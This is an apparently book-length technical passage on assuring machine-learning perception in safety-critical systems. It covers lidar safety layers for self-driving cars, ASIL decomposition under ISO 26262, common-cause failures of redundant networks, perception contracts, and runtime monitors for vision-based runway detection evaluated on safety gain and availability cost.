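In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high. These values gave a speed of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the proof covers an obstacle of this height only at much shorter distances.

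Dense fog would reduce the range of this lidar to 1 metre. With the same safety margin of 0.1 metres, the formula gives a speed of 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h. The car would also need information on how thick the fog is, and Bansal and colleagues leave accurate calculation of the range to future work.

The assumed reaction time was too short, because the longest computing times for detecting obstacles and handling faults in the same experiments add up to 0.048 seconds. Using this figure lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s, but an assessor would still insist on it.

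### Tests of the lidar layer

Bansal and colleagues ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counted frame by frame. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

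If the 7,565 sightings were independent, this result would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95 per cent confidence. The evidence is weaker because successive frames show the same objects. The safety argument therefore rests mainly on the proof, and the recordings help to check that the proof's conditions hold on real roads in clear weather.

In the simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 metres away. The researchers deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's detections. Below 17.71 m/s, the car with the safety layer had the same outcomes as one that braked immediately. Above that speed, it collided more often.

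The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Lidar supplies its own light, so the safety layer could well detect the woman in dark clothes at night, but the theorem does not guarantee that the car will stop in time if she steps into its path. The proof covers the separation of obstacles from the road but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise, where an error could remove a real obstacle.

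Third, the safety layer can only brake, and a sudden stop in a motorway lane can itself cause a crash. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a vehicle reaches a safe state when a faulty function switches off, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating.

### Cooperation between the layers

The earlier design also brakes too often because its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are. *Synergistic Simplex* addresses this by linking the safety layer and the learned component in both directions.

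Through the first link, the safety layer sends the learned planner the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The guarantee does not depend on the planner's quality, because the car carries out only the verified braking action or commands that have passed the check.

The second link sends the safety layer the lane positions that the learned system detects. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety component from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable here because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's outputs. They rule out any output that the obstacle detector relies on, because a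 single fault could then affect both the detector and the component that checks it.

The second link adds some risk if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected missed obstacle does so, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

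| Design | Probability of unsafe driving when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex with the lane link | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this increase because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They compare assuming that lane detection works to assuming that the brakes work, an assumption the earlier design also makes. The comparison is not fully convincing, because engineers can develop brakes to ASIL D, while the lane positions come from an unverified network.

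An assessor would also need to know how often the two functions fail together. In the experiments, both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single network that receives camera and lidar data. Neither output is used to compute the other, but an unfamiliar road could still cause errors in both. The formal definition of independence concerns connections between functions, so it does not rule out shared causes of failure.

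The main experiments ran in the driving simulator CARLA, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a nearby lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
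|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex with the lane link | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

No car hit the obstacle in the nearby lane. The lane link clearly reduced unnecessary stops, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of how much. The experiments did not include faulty lane detection, the situation where the link could cause harm.

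TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions from the safety layer, so the researchers tested the other link in a different simulator, nuPlan. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The planner had to start changing lanes before the car entered the braking zone. Nobody has yet tested both links in one driving system.

### Splitting an ASIL between two components

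ISO 26262 has its own rules for sharing a safety requirement between components. They appear in Part 9 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), together with the analysis of dependent failures. Under ASIL decomposition, engineers may develop two components to lower levels than the original requirement if each can fulfil it alone and they are sufficiently independent. No Magic, a software supplier, lists the permitted combinations:

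| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D) or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C) or C(C) + QM(C) |

The letter in brackets records the original level, and QM stands for ordinary quality management. If the components are not sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

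Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, consider a motor that must not start by mistake, a requirement rated ASIL D. An unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain vehicle speed, so they add a check that blocks the motor above that speed. If the check ran on the main processor, it would share memory and an operating system with the main program, and a single fault could disable both. They therefore put the check on a separate programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, at about a tenth of the cost of a full processor.

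The chip can then carry ASIL D and the main processor QM, or the chip can carry ASIL A and the main processor ASIL C. The combination B(D) + B(D) would require two nearly equivalent processors with differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan consider prohibitively expensive. The numerical targets for random hardware failures remain those of ASIL D with any split.

Perception Simplex resembles the combination D(D) + QM(D), because the lidar layer alone supports the guarantee. This works only for the hazards the proof covers. For a pedestrian who steps into the road, a manufacturer might want to combine two learned detectors as B(D) + B(D), and would then have to show that the detectors rarely miss the same person.

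### Why two networks may fail together

Suppose each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both detectors. The joint probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 1 in 20,000. The pair is about 50 times worse than the independent calculation suggests, and nearly all of the joint misses come from the shared causes. Even if only 1 miss in 1,000 had a shared cause, the joint rate would roughly double.

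Two networks can share many causes of failure. If two teams train on similar photographs, both collections may lack pedestrians at night. The teams may also follow the same labelling rules, under which a person mostly hidden by a van is not labelled as a pedestrian. Using different network designs or random starting weights does not remove these gaps. Two cameras facing the same low sun can also fail together, even if their networks have nothing in common.

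In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They conclude from the available performance data that a single learned channel cannot meet the required hazard rate, so they propose two channels. When both detect an obstacle, the system uses the shorter of the two measured distances. They prefer one channel to use conventional image processing without AI, but accept two differently trained networks as an alternative. In either case, developers must test statistically whether the channels are independent.

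Such a test needs a large amount of data. In 100,000 independent encounters with pedestrians, each of the detectors above would miss about 100 people. The expected number of people missed by both would be 0.1 if the detectors were independent and about 5 if 5 per cent of misses had a common cause, a difference the test could probably detect. But if only 1 miss in 1,000 had a common cause, the expected number would be about 0.2, and developers would need millions of encounters to distinguish it from 0.1. Even a very large test set would not reveal a shared weakness in the dark if it contained no night scenes.

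Different sensors can help because they have different weaknesses. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a separate encoder for each kind of sensor. Each encoder converts sensor data into an internal representation, and the network combines these representations. Kirchner and colleagues compare the encoders to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition.

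The comparison is premature. The paper's implementation converts the lidar data into a depth image, aligns it with the camera image and passes the combined data through one vision transformer. A fault in that transformer could affect both sensors' data. The paper reports no experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work. The case for diversity is stronger in Perception Simplex, because its lidar algorithm is not trained. However, Apollo and TransFuser++ also use lidar, so a lidar fault could still affect both layers.

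### Contracts between perception and control

A redundant detector can catch a missed obstacle, but perception can also be slightly wrong. A perception contract states how large these errors can be before the controller becomes unsafe.

Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop, and its controller brakes when the perceived gap to the vehicle ahead is 35 metres or less. The car brakes in time if perception overestimates the gap by at most 5 metres, because the perceived gap is then no more than 35 metres when the true gap is 30. With a larger overestimate, it might brake too late.

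Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let x be the true state, e the environment (such as the weather) and h(x, e) the output of perception. The contract M assigns to each state a set M(x) of permitted outputs. It must meet two conditions for every state x in a chosen safe set R:

- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every environment e that the contract covers.
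- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is also in R.

Engineers can often prove correctness, because it concerns the controller and the car's motion. Conformance is difficult to prove for a learned component. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies contracts to automatic landing, estimates conformance from samples because the perception system is a black box. The height condition for the lidar layer works like a contract, and the layer's conformance to it follows from geometry as long as the conditions on weather, surfaces and obstacle position hold.

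Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. The car's true state is unknown, so the system computes every state that could have produced the perceived value and acts on the most dangerous one. If the perceived gap is 33 metres and the error can be up to 5 metres either way, the true gap is between 28 and 38 metres, so the controller acts as if it were 28.

The method was tested in CARLA on a system that followed a lane and kept its distance from the car ahead. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with learned perception. The other 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8 per cent.

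In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state sometimes lay outside the range the method calculated. A neural network had learned these ranges from about 5,000 examples, and on new data they contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. That is enough to improve the driving usefully, but the safety theorem requires 100 per cent. An assessor can see from the contract exactly which claim still lacks evidence.

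### Modular and end-to-end driving software

Contracts and safety checks are easiest to apply when the driving software has separate parts. A modular system might have one component that detects objects, another that plans a path and a third that steers. An end-to-end network instead learns to map sensor data directly to a trajectory or to steering and braking commands. Developers choose between these designs before training, whereas the attempt to split a sign classifier started with a finished network.

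Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit interfaces in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Safety requirements refer to objects, distances and rules, so a system that represents them explicitly is easier to test and verify. The interface should also include the uncertainty of each detection and output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that a planner can slow down for a doubtful object instead of treating every detection as certain. Separate outputs also help investigators determine whether perception or planning caused an error.

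The main argument for end-to-end networks is that interfaces between components can discard useful information. For example, a list of boxes and speeds might omit that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that information and uncertainty can be lost at each interface. End-to-end training can instead adjust all the layers for the final task. Concept bottlenecks had a similar drawback on the bird task, but that result does not show how large the drawback would be in driving.

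A separate checker weakens the safety objection to end-to-end networks. Hobbs and colleagues stress that run time assurance does not depend on the main controller's internal structure. The CARLA experiments support this, since the lidar layer prevented collisions even though TransFuser++ is an end-to-end network. Modular software still has an advantage after the checker finds an obstacle, because its planner can use the new information to drive around it.

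Recent designs differ in what they keep:

| System | Intermediate outputs | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Apollo 5.0, as used in Perception Simplex | Object detections and other results from separate modules | Lidar safety layer, added by the researchers |
| TransFuser++, as used in Synergistic Simplex | Object detections and lane positions | Lidar safety layer, added by the researchers |
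| Transformer proposed by Kirchner and colleagues | Shared internal representation, from which decoders can produce object boxes | None yet; monitoring is future work |
| Architecture proposed by Zheng and colleagues | Explicit model of objects and their relations | Runtime monitor and verified backup controller |

The last proposal has a co-author at TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops driving software. The table describes research systems and proposals, so it is weak evidence of what manufacturers install in production cars.

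Like a readable concept, a correct box around a pedestrian in an end-to-end network's intermediate outputs may have no effect on what the network does. To find out, developers would have to alter the detection and test whether the trajectory changes. In a modular system, the planner receives the detection as an input, so an assessor can trace the connection directly.

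## Runway detection: three kinds of runtime monitor on one task

The lidar layer can check a learned obstacle detector because simple geometry is enough to find a solid object. No equally simple program can find a runway in a camera image, so engineers who use a network for that task have to check the flight conditions, the image or the network itself for signs that the detection may be wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one monitor of each kind for the same runway detector and tested them separately and together.

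### The landing task

A vision-based landing system calculates the aircraft's position from camera images of the runway. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) describes three stages. First, a network draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box. The system then finds features such as the runway's four corners, and finally calculates the position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later stages work less well, and the position becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible.

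Dario and colleagues studied only the first stage. They used synthetic images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, made with Google Earth Studio. They trained YOLOv5-n, a smaller version of a common object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image contains one runway.

A box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5. For example, if the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low, the overlap is 8,100 pixels and the combined area is 11,900. The ratio is 0.68, so the box counts as an error. A whole image counted as wrong if it had a missed runway or a false box.

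By this measure, the detector got 20.2 per cent of the test images wrong. A larger network or a looser threshold would probably reduce this error rate, so the experiment is more useful for comparing monitors than for judging what runway detectors can achieve.

### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain. For this task, the domain requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image, in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The monitor checks only the limits of the cone:

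| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

These are fixed rules about measured quantities, so engineers can verify the monitor by ordinary methods. It needs other sensors, such as GPS for the position and an inertial unit for the angles. Relying on GPS limits its use in a system meant to replace GPS guidance, since a GPS failure would disable the monitor when the camera was most needed. The monitor also cannot detect fog, because the image collection has no weather data.

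Dario and colleagues applied the same limits to their training data, removing images outside the cone before training. This left 7,868 of the 12,212 available images, about 64 per cent.

### Checking the image

An OOD monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. The one in this experiment calculates four statistics for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each statistic, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that exclude the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor rejects an image if any value falls outside its limits.

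This calculation is fast and independent of the detector, but it does not identify what the image shows. A straight motorway in good light could have the same four statistics as a runway.

Many published OOD detectors use a network's activations instead. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and related data, because an unusual activation can come from a strange image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

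### Checking the network

An OMS monitor tries to detect inputs that are out of model scope, meaning that this particular network gets them wrong. If f(x) is the network's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model scope is the set of inputs for which

f(x) = Ω(x)

A perfect OMS monitor would reject every input outside this set and no others. The correct answer is unknown during a flight, so a real monitor must rely on indirect signs.

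Dario and colleagues used a box-abstraction monitor, a type described in *Outside the Box* (2019). They ran the detector on the training images and, for each correct detection, recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. They then divided these records into groups and enclosed each group in the smallest possible box. These boxes are regions of activation space, unrelated to the bounding boxes drawn on the image.

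For example, suppose the layer has two neurons and one group contains the activations (1, 3), (1.5, 3.5) and (2, 4). Its box covers values from 1 to 2 for the first neuron and from 3 to 4 for the second. The monitor accepts a new detection with activations (1.8, 3.2) because it falls inside the box. It rejects one with (1.8, 5) unless another box contains it. Several small boxes work better than one large box because the large box would also enclose the empty space between groups.

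Other monitors use different signs:

- A softmax monitor uses the network's own confidence. The softmax function turns output scores z₁, …, zₙ into values that add up to 1, with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). If "runway" scores 3 and "road" scores 1, the value for "runway" is 0.88, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the answer. The weakness is that networks are often very confident when they are wrong.
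- A distance-based monitor measures how far the activations are from their typical values. For a single neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance is |a − μ| / σ. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to a whole layer and takes account of neurons that vary together.
- An activation-pattern monitor, as in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), records only whether each neuron is on or off. If training produced the pattern 10110, the monitor can also accept 10111, which differs in one position. The data structure that stores the patterns has a practical limit of around 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most affect the decision. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes this method alongside monitors that store the range of each neuron's values, as the box method does.

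### Enlarging the box with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which supplied the error allowances for rules over time, can also allow for errors in the runway box. Zouzou and colleagues measured how far the true runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box in a set of calibration images. They set each side's margin with the same ranking rule as before, but divided the permitted error rate α by four because a failure on any side cuts off part of the runway. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.3, each margin is the 93rd smallest distance for that side. A guarantee of 99 per cent would need at least 399 images.

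Zouzou and colleagues tested two detectors with α = 0.3, meaning that at least 70 per cent of the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway. Between 73.9 and 77.1 per cent did, with margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side. Before enlargement, the detectors had average precision, a standard measure of detection, of 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100. When a correct box also had to contain the whole runway, these scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3. Enlargement raised them to between 52.7 and 56.9.

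The method fixes a fault that the standard measure does not reveal. But a target of 70 per cent is far too low for landing an aircraft, and the guarantee assumes that the calibration images match the conditions of use. The method also gives no warning about individual images, because the margin is a fixed number of pixels or a fixed proportion of the predicted box.

### Measuring what a monitor achieves

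Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. In their general form, these compare the safety and the progress of the whole system with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that counts images:

- Safety gain is the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
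- Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. An assessor also needs the error rate among accepted images, because the rest of the system acts on those:

residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

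### Results on ordinary images

The table converts the results on the 2,212 test images to numbers per 1,000 images. The last column applies the formula above.

| Monitors | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | All accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 1,000 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 795 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 809 | 19.9% |
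| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 894 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 723 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 592 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch nearly half of the errors, but they also reject 311 correct images. The system accepts only 592 images, of which 105 are still wrong. The error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The OMS monitor alone achieves most of this improvement while accepting 894 images.

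The gain is so small because two of the three monitors catch few more errors than random rejection would. Together, the three monitors reject 408 images per 1,000 and catch 97 errors, while rejecting 408 at random would catch about 82. The ODD monitor catches 46 where chance would give 41, and the OOD monitor catches 41 where chance would give 39. With 2,212 images, these two differences could easily be due to luck. The OMS monitor is clearly better than chance, catching 40 errors where random rejection would catch 21.

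Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors.

The ODD monitor should reject images from outside the cone even when the detector finds the runway, because the safety case does not apply there. These figures do not measure that purpose. How often the monitor rejects a correct detection also depends on how often an aircraft leaves the cone. About a fifth of the test images lie outside it, which probably reflects how the collection was assembled more than how pilots fly.

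The OOD monitor's false alarms are harder to justify. If its limits cut off 1 per cent of training images at each end of all four statistics, it should reject at most 8 per cent of images that resemble the training data, but it rejected 19 per cent of the test images. The training images covered only 22 runways, so new scenery alone may have triggered it.

The OMS monitor has a different blind spot. It examines the activations behind each detected runway, so it cannot check images where the detector draws no box. The detector's precision was 0.869 and its recall 0.781. On 2,212 images with one runway each, these figures imply about 484 missed runways and 260 wrong boxes, so at least 224 images, a tenth of the set, had no box. This estimate is rough, because 484 misses would give an error rate of 21.9 per cent and the published rate is 20.2.

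Every image within the operating domain shows a runway, so a rule that raised an alarm whenever the detector found none would catch about 100 errors per 1,000 images without rejecting any correct detections. The three monitors together catch the same number. The remaining errors, in which the detector draws a box in the wrong place, are more dangerous because the system receives a position that looks valid. The OMS monitor catches at least a third of these, so it is more useful than it appears from its overall figures.

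### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with five types of corruption, each at three levels. The flight data stayed the same, so they tested only the OOD and OMS monitors. The table shows one level of each corruption, and every figure is a percentage of all images.

| Corruption (level) | Detector wrong | OOD: wrong, rejected | OOD: right, rejected | OMS: wrong, rejected | OMS: right, rejected |
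|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (3) | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur (2) | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Fog (3) | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur (2) | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian noise (3) | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

In five of the 15 settings, including three in the table, the OOD monitor rejects every image. It therefore catches every error, but switching the detector off would have the same effect. Rejecting every image is reasonable in heavy noise, where the detector is usually wrong. In the thickest fog, however, the detector is still right on about 71 per cent of images, and the monitor rejects nearly all of them.

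Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates here because such corruptions are rare. But fog can last for a whole approach, which would leave the crew without the system during a landing when they might particularly want help. The stated operating domain excludes fog anyway, so an airline would have to plan for landing in fog without the system.

Frosted blur is more worrying. At level 2, it nearly doubles the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejects almost the same share of images (19.4 per cent) as it does without corruption. The blur evidently leaves the four statistics within their usual ranges. Engineers could add a fifth statistic that responds to it, but they would first have to know that the monitor misses this kind of blur.

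The OMS monitor performs worst under heavy noise. The detector is wrong on only 36 per cent of the images the monitor rejects, compared with 89 per cent of those it accepts, so an error is less likely when the monitor raises an alarm. This is probably because noise often prevents the detector from drawing any box, and the monitor cannot reject an empty output.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability achieved with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

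### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The OOD monitor's weak performance on ordinary images fits an earlier argument by an overlapping team. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, because detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for catching errors.

They argue, in part, that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 per cent. Nothing in the images determines which step counts as out of distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

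Networks also fail on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues knew which of their test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. They tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed objects from classes the network had never learned, so every answer it gave on them was wrong. These sets are the easiest case for an OOD detector, but in more than half of the tests on them, even the perfect detector missed over 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did worse on altered photographs and on images deliberately changed to deceive the network.

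In operation, the share of errors missed could be much higher, because most inputs are familiar. Suppose a network errs on 5 per cent of familiar images and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 images, it would make 495 errors on familiar images and 50 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would miss 91 per cent of the errors.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the box method was clearly the most cautious in the tests on errors, but not in the tests on unfamiliar images. They found that developers should build the boxes only from training images the network classifies correctly, as Dario and colleagues later did. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average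 share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent and had almost no effect on precision.

Hodge and colleagues, in their review from the University of York, agree that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and they criticise studies that treat the two as the same. They still see a role for OOD detection at every stage of development:

- In the specification, engineers can set a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate.
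- In data management, they can use it to find gaps, wrong labels and images that do not belong. The removal of images outside the landing cone served a similar purpose.
- In training and verification, it can reveal parts of the operating domain that the model has not learned well, and its results can count towards the decision to release the software.
- In operation, it can flag single strange inputs as well as slow changes, such as plants growing in a field where a robot works. A lasting change may require developers to retrain the model and the monitor and to revise the safety case.

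The two positions are compatible because they support different claims. An assessor who reads that a detector errs on 1 image in 1,000 needs a reason to believe that the figure still applies in operation. OOD detection can help by showing when inputs no longer resemble the test data, but it does not reduce the errors already included in the figure. Developers need an OMS monitor or a better detector to do that.

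### What happens after an alarm

Rejecting an image prevents harm only if the system can then do something safer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends testing monitors within the whole system, for example by simulating the same situations with and without the monitor.

Guerin and colleagues did this for a car in the CARLA simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car stopped if its detector found a person in a danger zone or its monitor raised an alarm. The monitor looked for low image contrast and for detections that appeared too suddenly. Across 53 runs with various image faults, they calculated the three measures first for detection errors in single images and then for accidents:

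| Basis | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When judged on individual images, the monitor catches three-quarters of the errors and rarely interferes, but in the full simulation it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80 per cent. So much driving time is lost because a single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the safety figures look better than they should. Dario and colleagues treated each image separately, so their results could change just as much in a simulated runway approach.

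False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that chooses an emergency landing site from a camera image. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute from wherever it is. A monitor that rejects a good site can therefore be worse than no monitor, and on some images the safety gain was negative.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, like the controllers in the Simplex architecture. A fail-degraded system keeps running at reduced performance, for instance at a lower speed.

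An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so it needs a backup or enough time to climb away and try again. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* describes a flight test in which an aircraft aborted its landing because of people on the ground, played by puppets. The OOD monitor in that paper inspired the one for runway detection. At 70 metres per second, a plausible speed for an airliner, the far end of the landing cone is about 80 seconds from the runway and the near end about 2 seconds. An alarm that could be routine at the far end could therefore come too late at the near end.

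### Monitors as safety mechanisms

Under ISO 26262, which applies to road vehicles and not aircraft, a carmaker with a similar monitor would have to decide whether it counts as a safety mechanism, a technical measure that detects faults or controls their effects. For hardware, engineers measure the strength of such a mechanism by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls.

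The nearest equivalent for a perception monitor is the safety gain divided by the detector's error rate. For the three runway monitors together, this is 0.097 / 0.202, or 48 per cent. But coverage depends heavily on the conditions. The OOD monitor's coverage is 20 per cent on ordinary images, 100 per cent under heavy noise and 16 per cent under frosted blur at level 2. Hardware engineers can weight each type of fault by its failure rate. For a network, a single coverage figure means little unless they know how often each condition occurs and how often the network fails in it, including conditions that nobody has thought of.

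A monitor's measured coverage also depends on how failure is defined. Yang and Wang's monitor checks a pedestrian detector against a rule that anyone within 30 metres must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of them, a coverage of 94 per cent. However, the same rule defined both the failures and the alarms. In the two missed cases, the detector had classified the pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover.

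A monitor must also raise few false alarms. Yang and Wang's raised none in 100 ordinary scenes, but they point out that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate extends to 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a car would react without cause in about 1 scene in 28. If each false alarm triggered hard braking, the monitor would create a new hazard, and developers would need to test far more than 100 scenes to rule that hazard out.

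The alarm and the response must also finish before the failure can cause harm, so the monitor's worst-case computing time needs a limit. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection report computing times and even fewer consider the worst case. Yang and Wang measured their monitor's load at less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's processor time, which is encouraging but does not establish a worst-case limit.

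An assessor would also ask what could disable both the detector and its monitor. The OMS monitor depends on the detector's activations, and the OOD monitor uses the same camera as the detector. The ODD monitor is the most independent and the easiest to verify, but it cannot detect an error made inside the cone. The limits of the other two come from training data, so a gap in that data can affect both the detector and its monitor.

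Aviation is developing its own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains operational design domains in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, which gives guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a developer of aircraft vision systems, treats OOD detection as part of the safety assessment. EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents them as a response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The specifications are generic, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to specific areas of aviation.

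Developers still have to translate conditions for the whole aircraft into limits for a network and its data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this step. In the runway task, for example, the landing cone is easy to specify, but more than a third of the available training images lay outside it, and the rest had no record of the weather.

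## Emergency braking for pedestrians: a complete safety case

Borg and colleagues make this translation for a car in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, working from the hazards of the whole vehicle down to limits for one network and its training images. Their system, SMIRK, brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. They built it to give researchers an open example of safety assurance for machine learning, and its code, images and safety case are all public.

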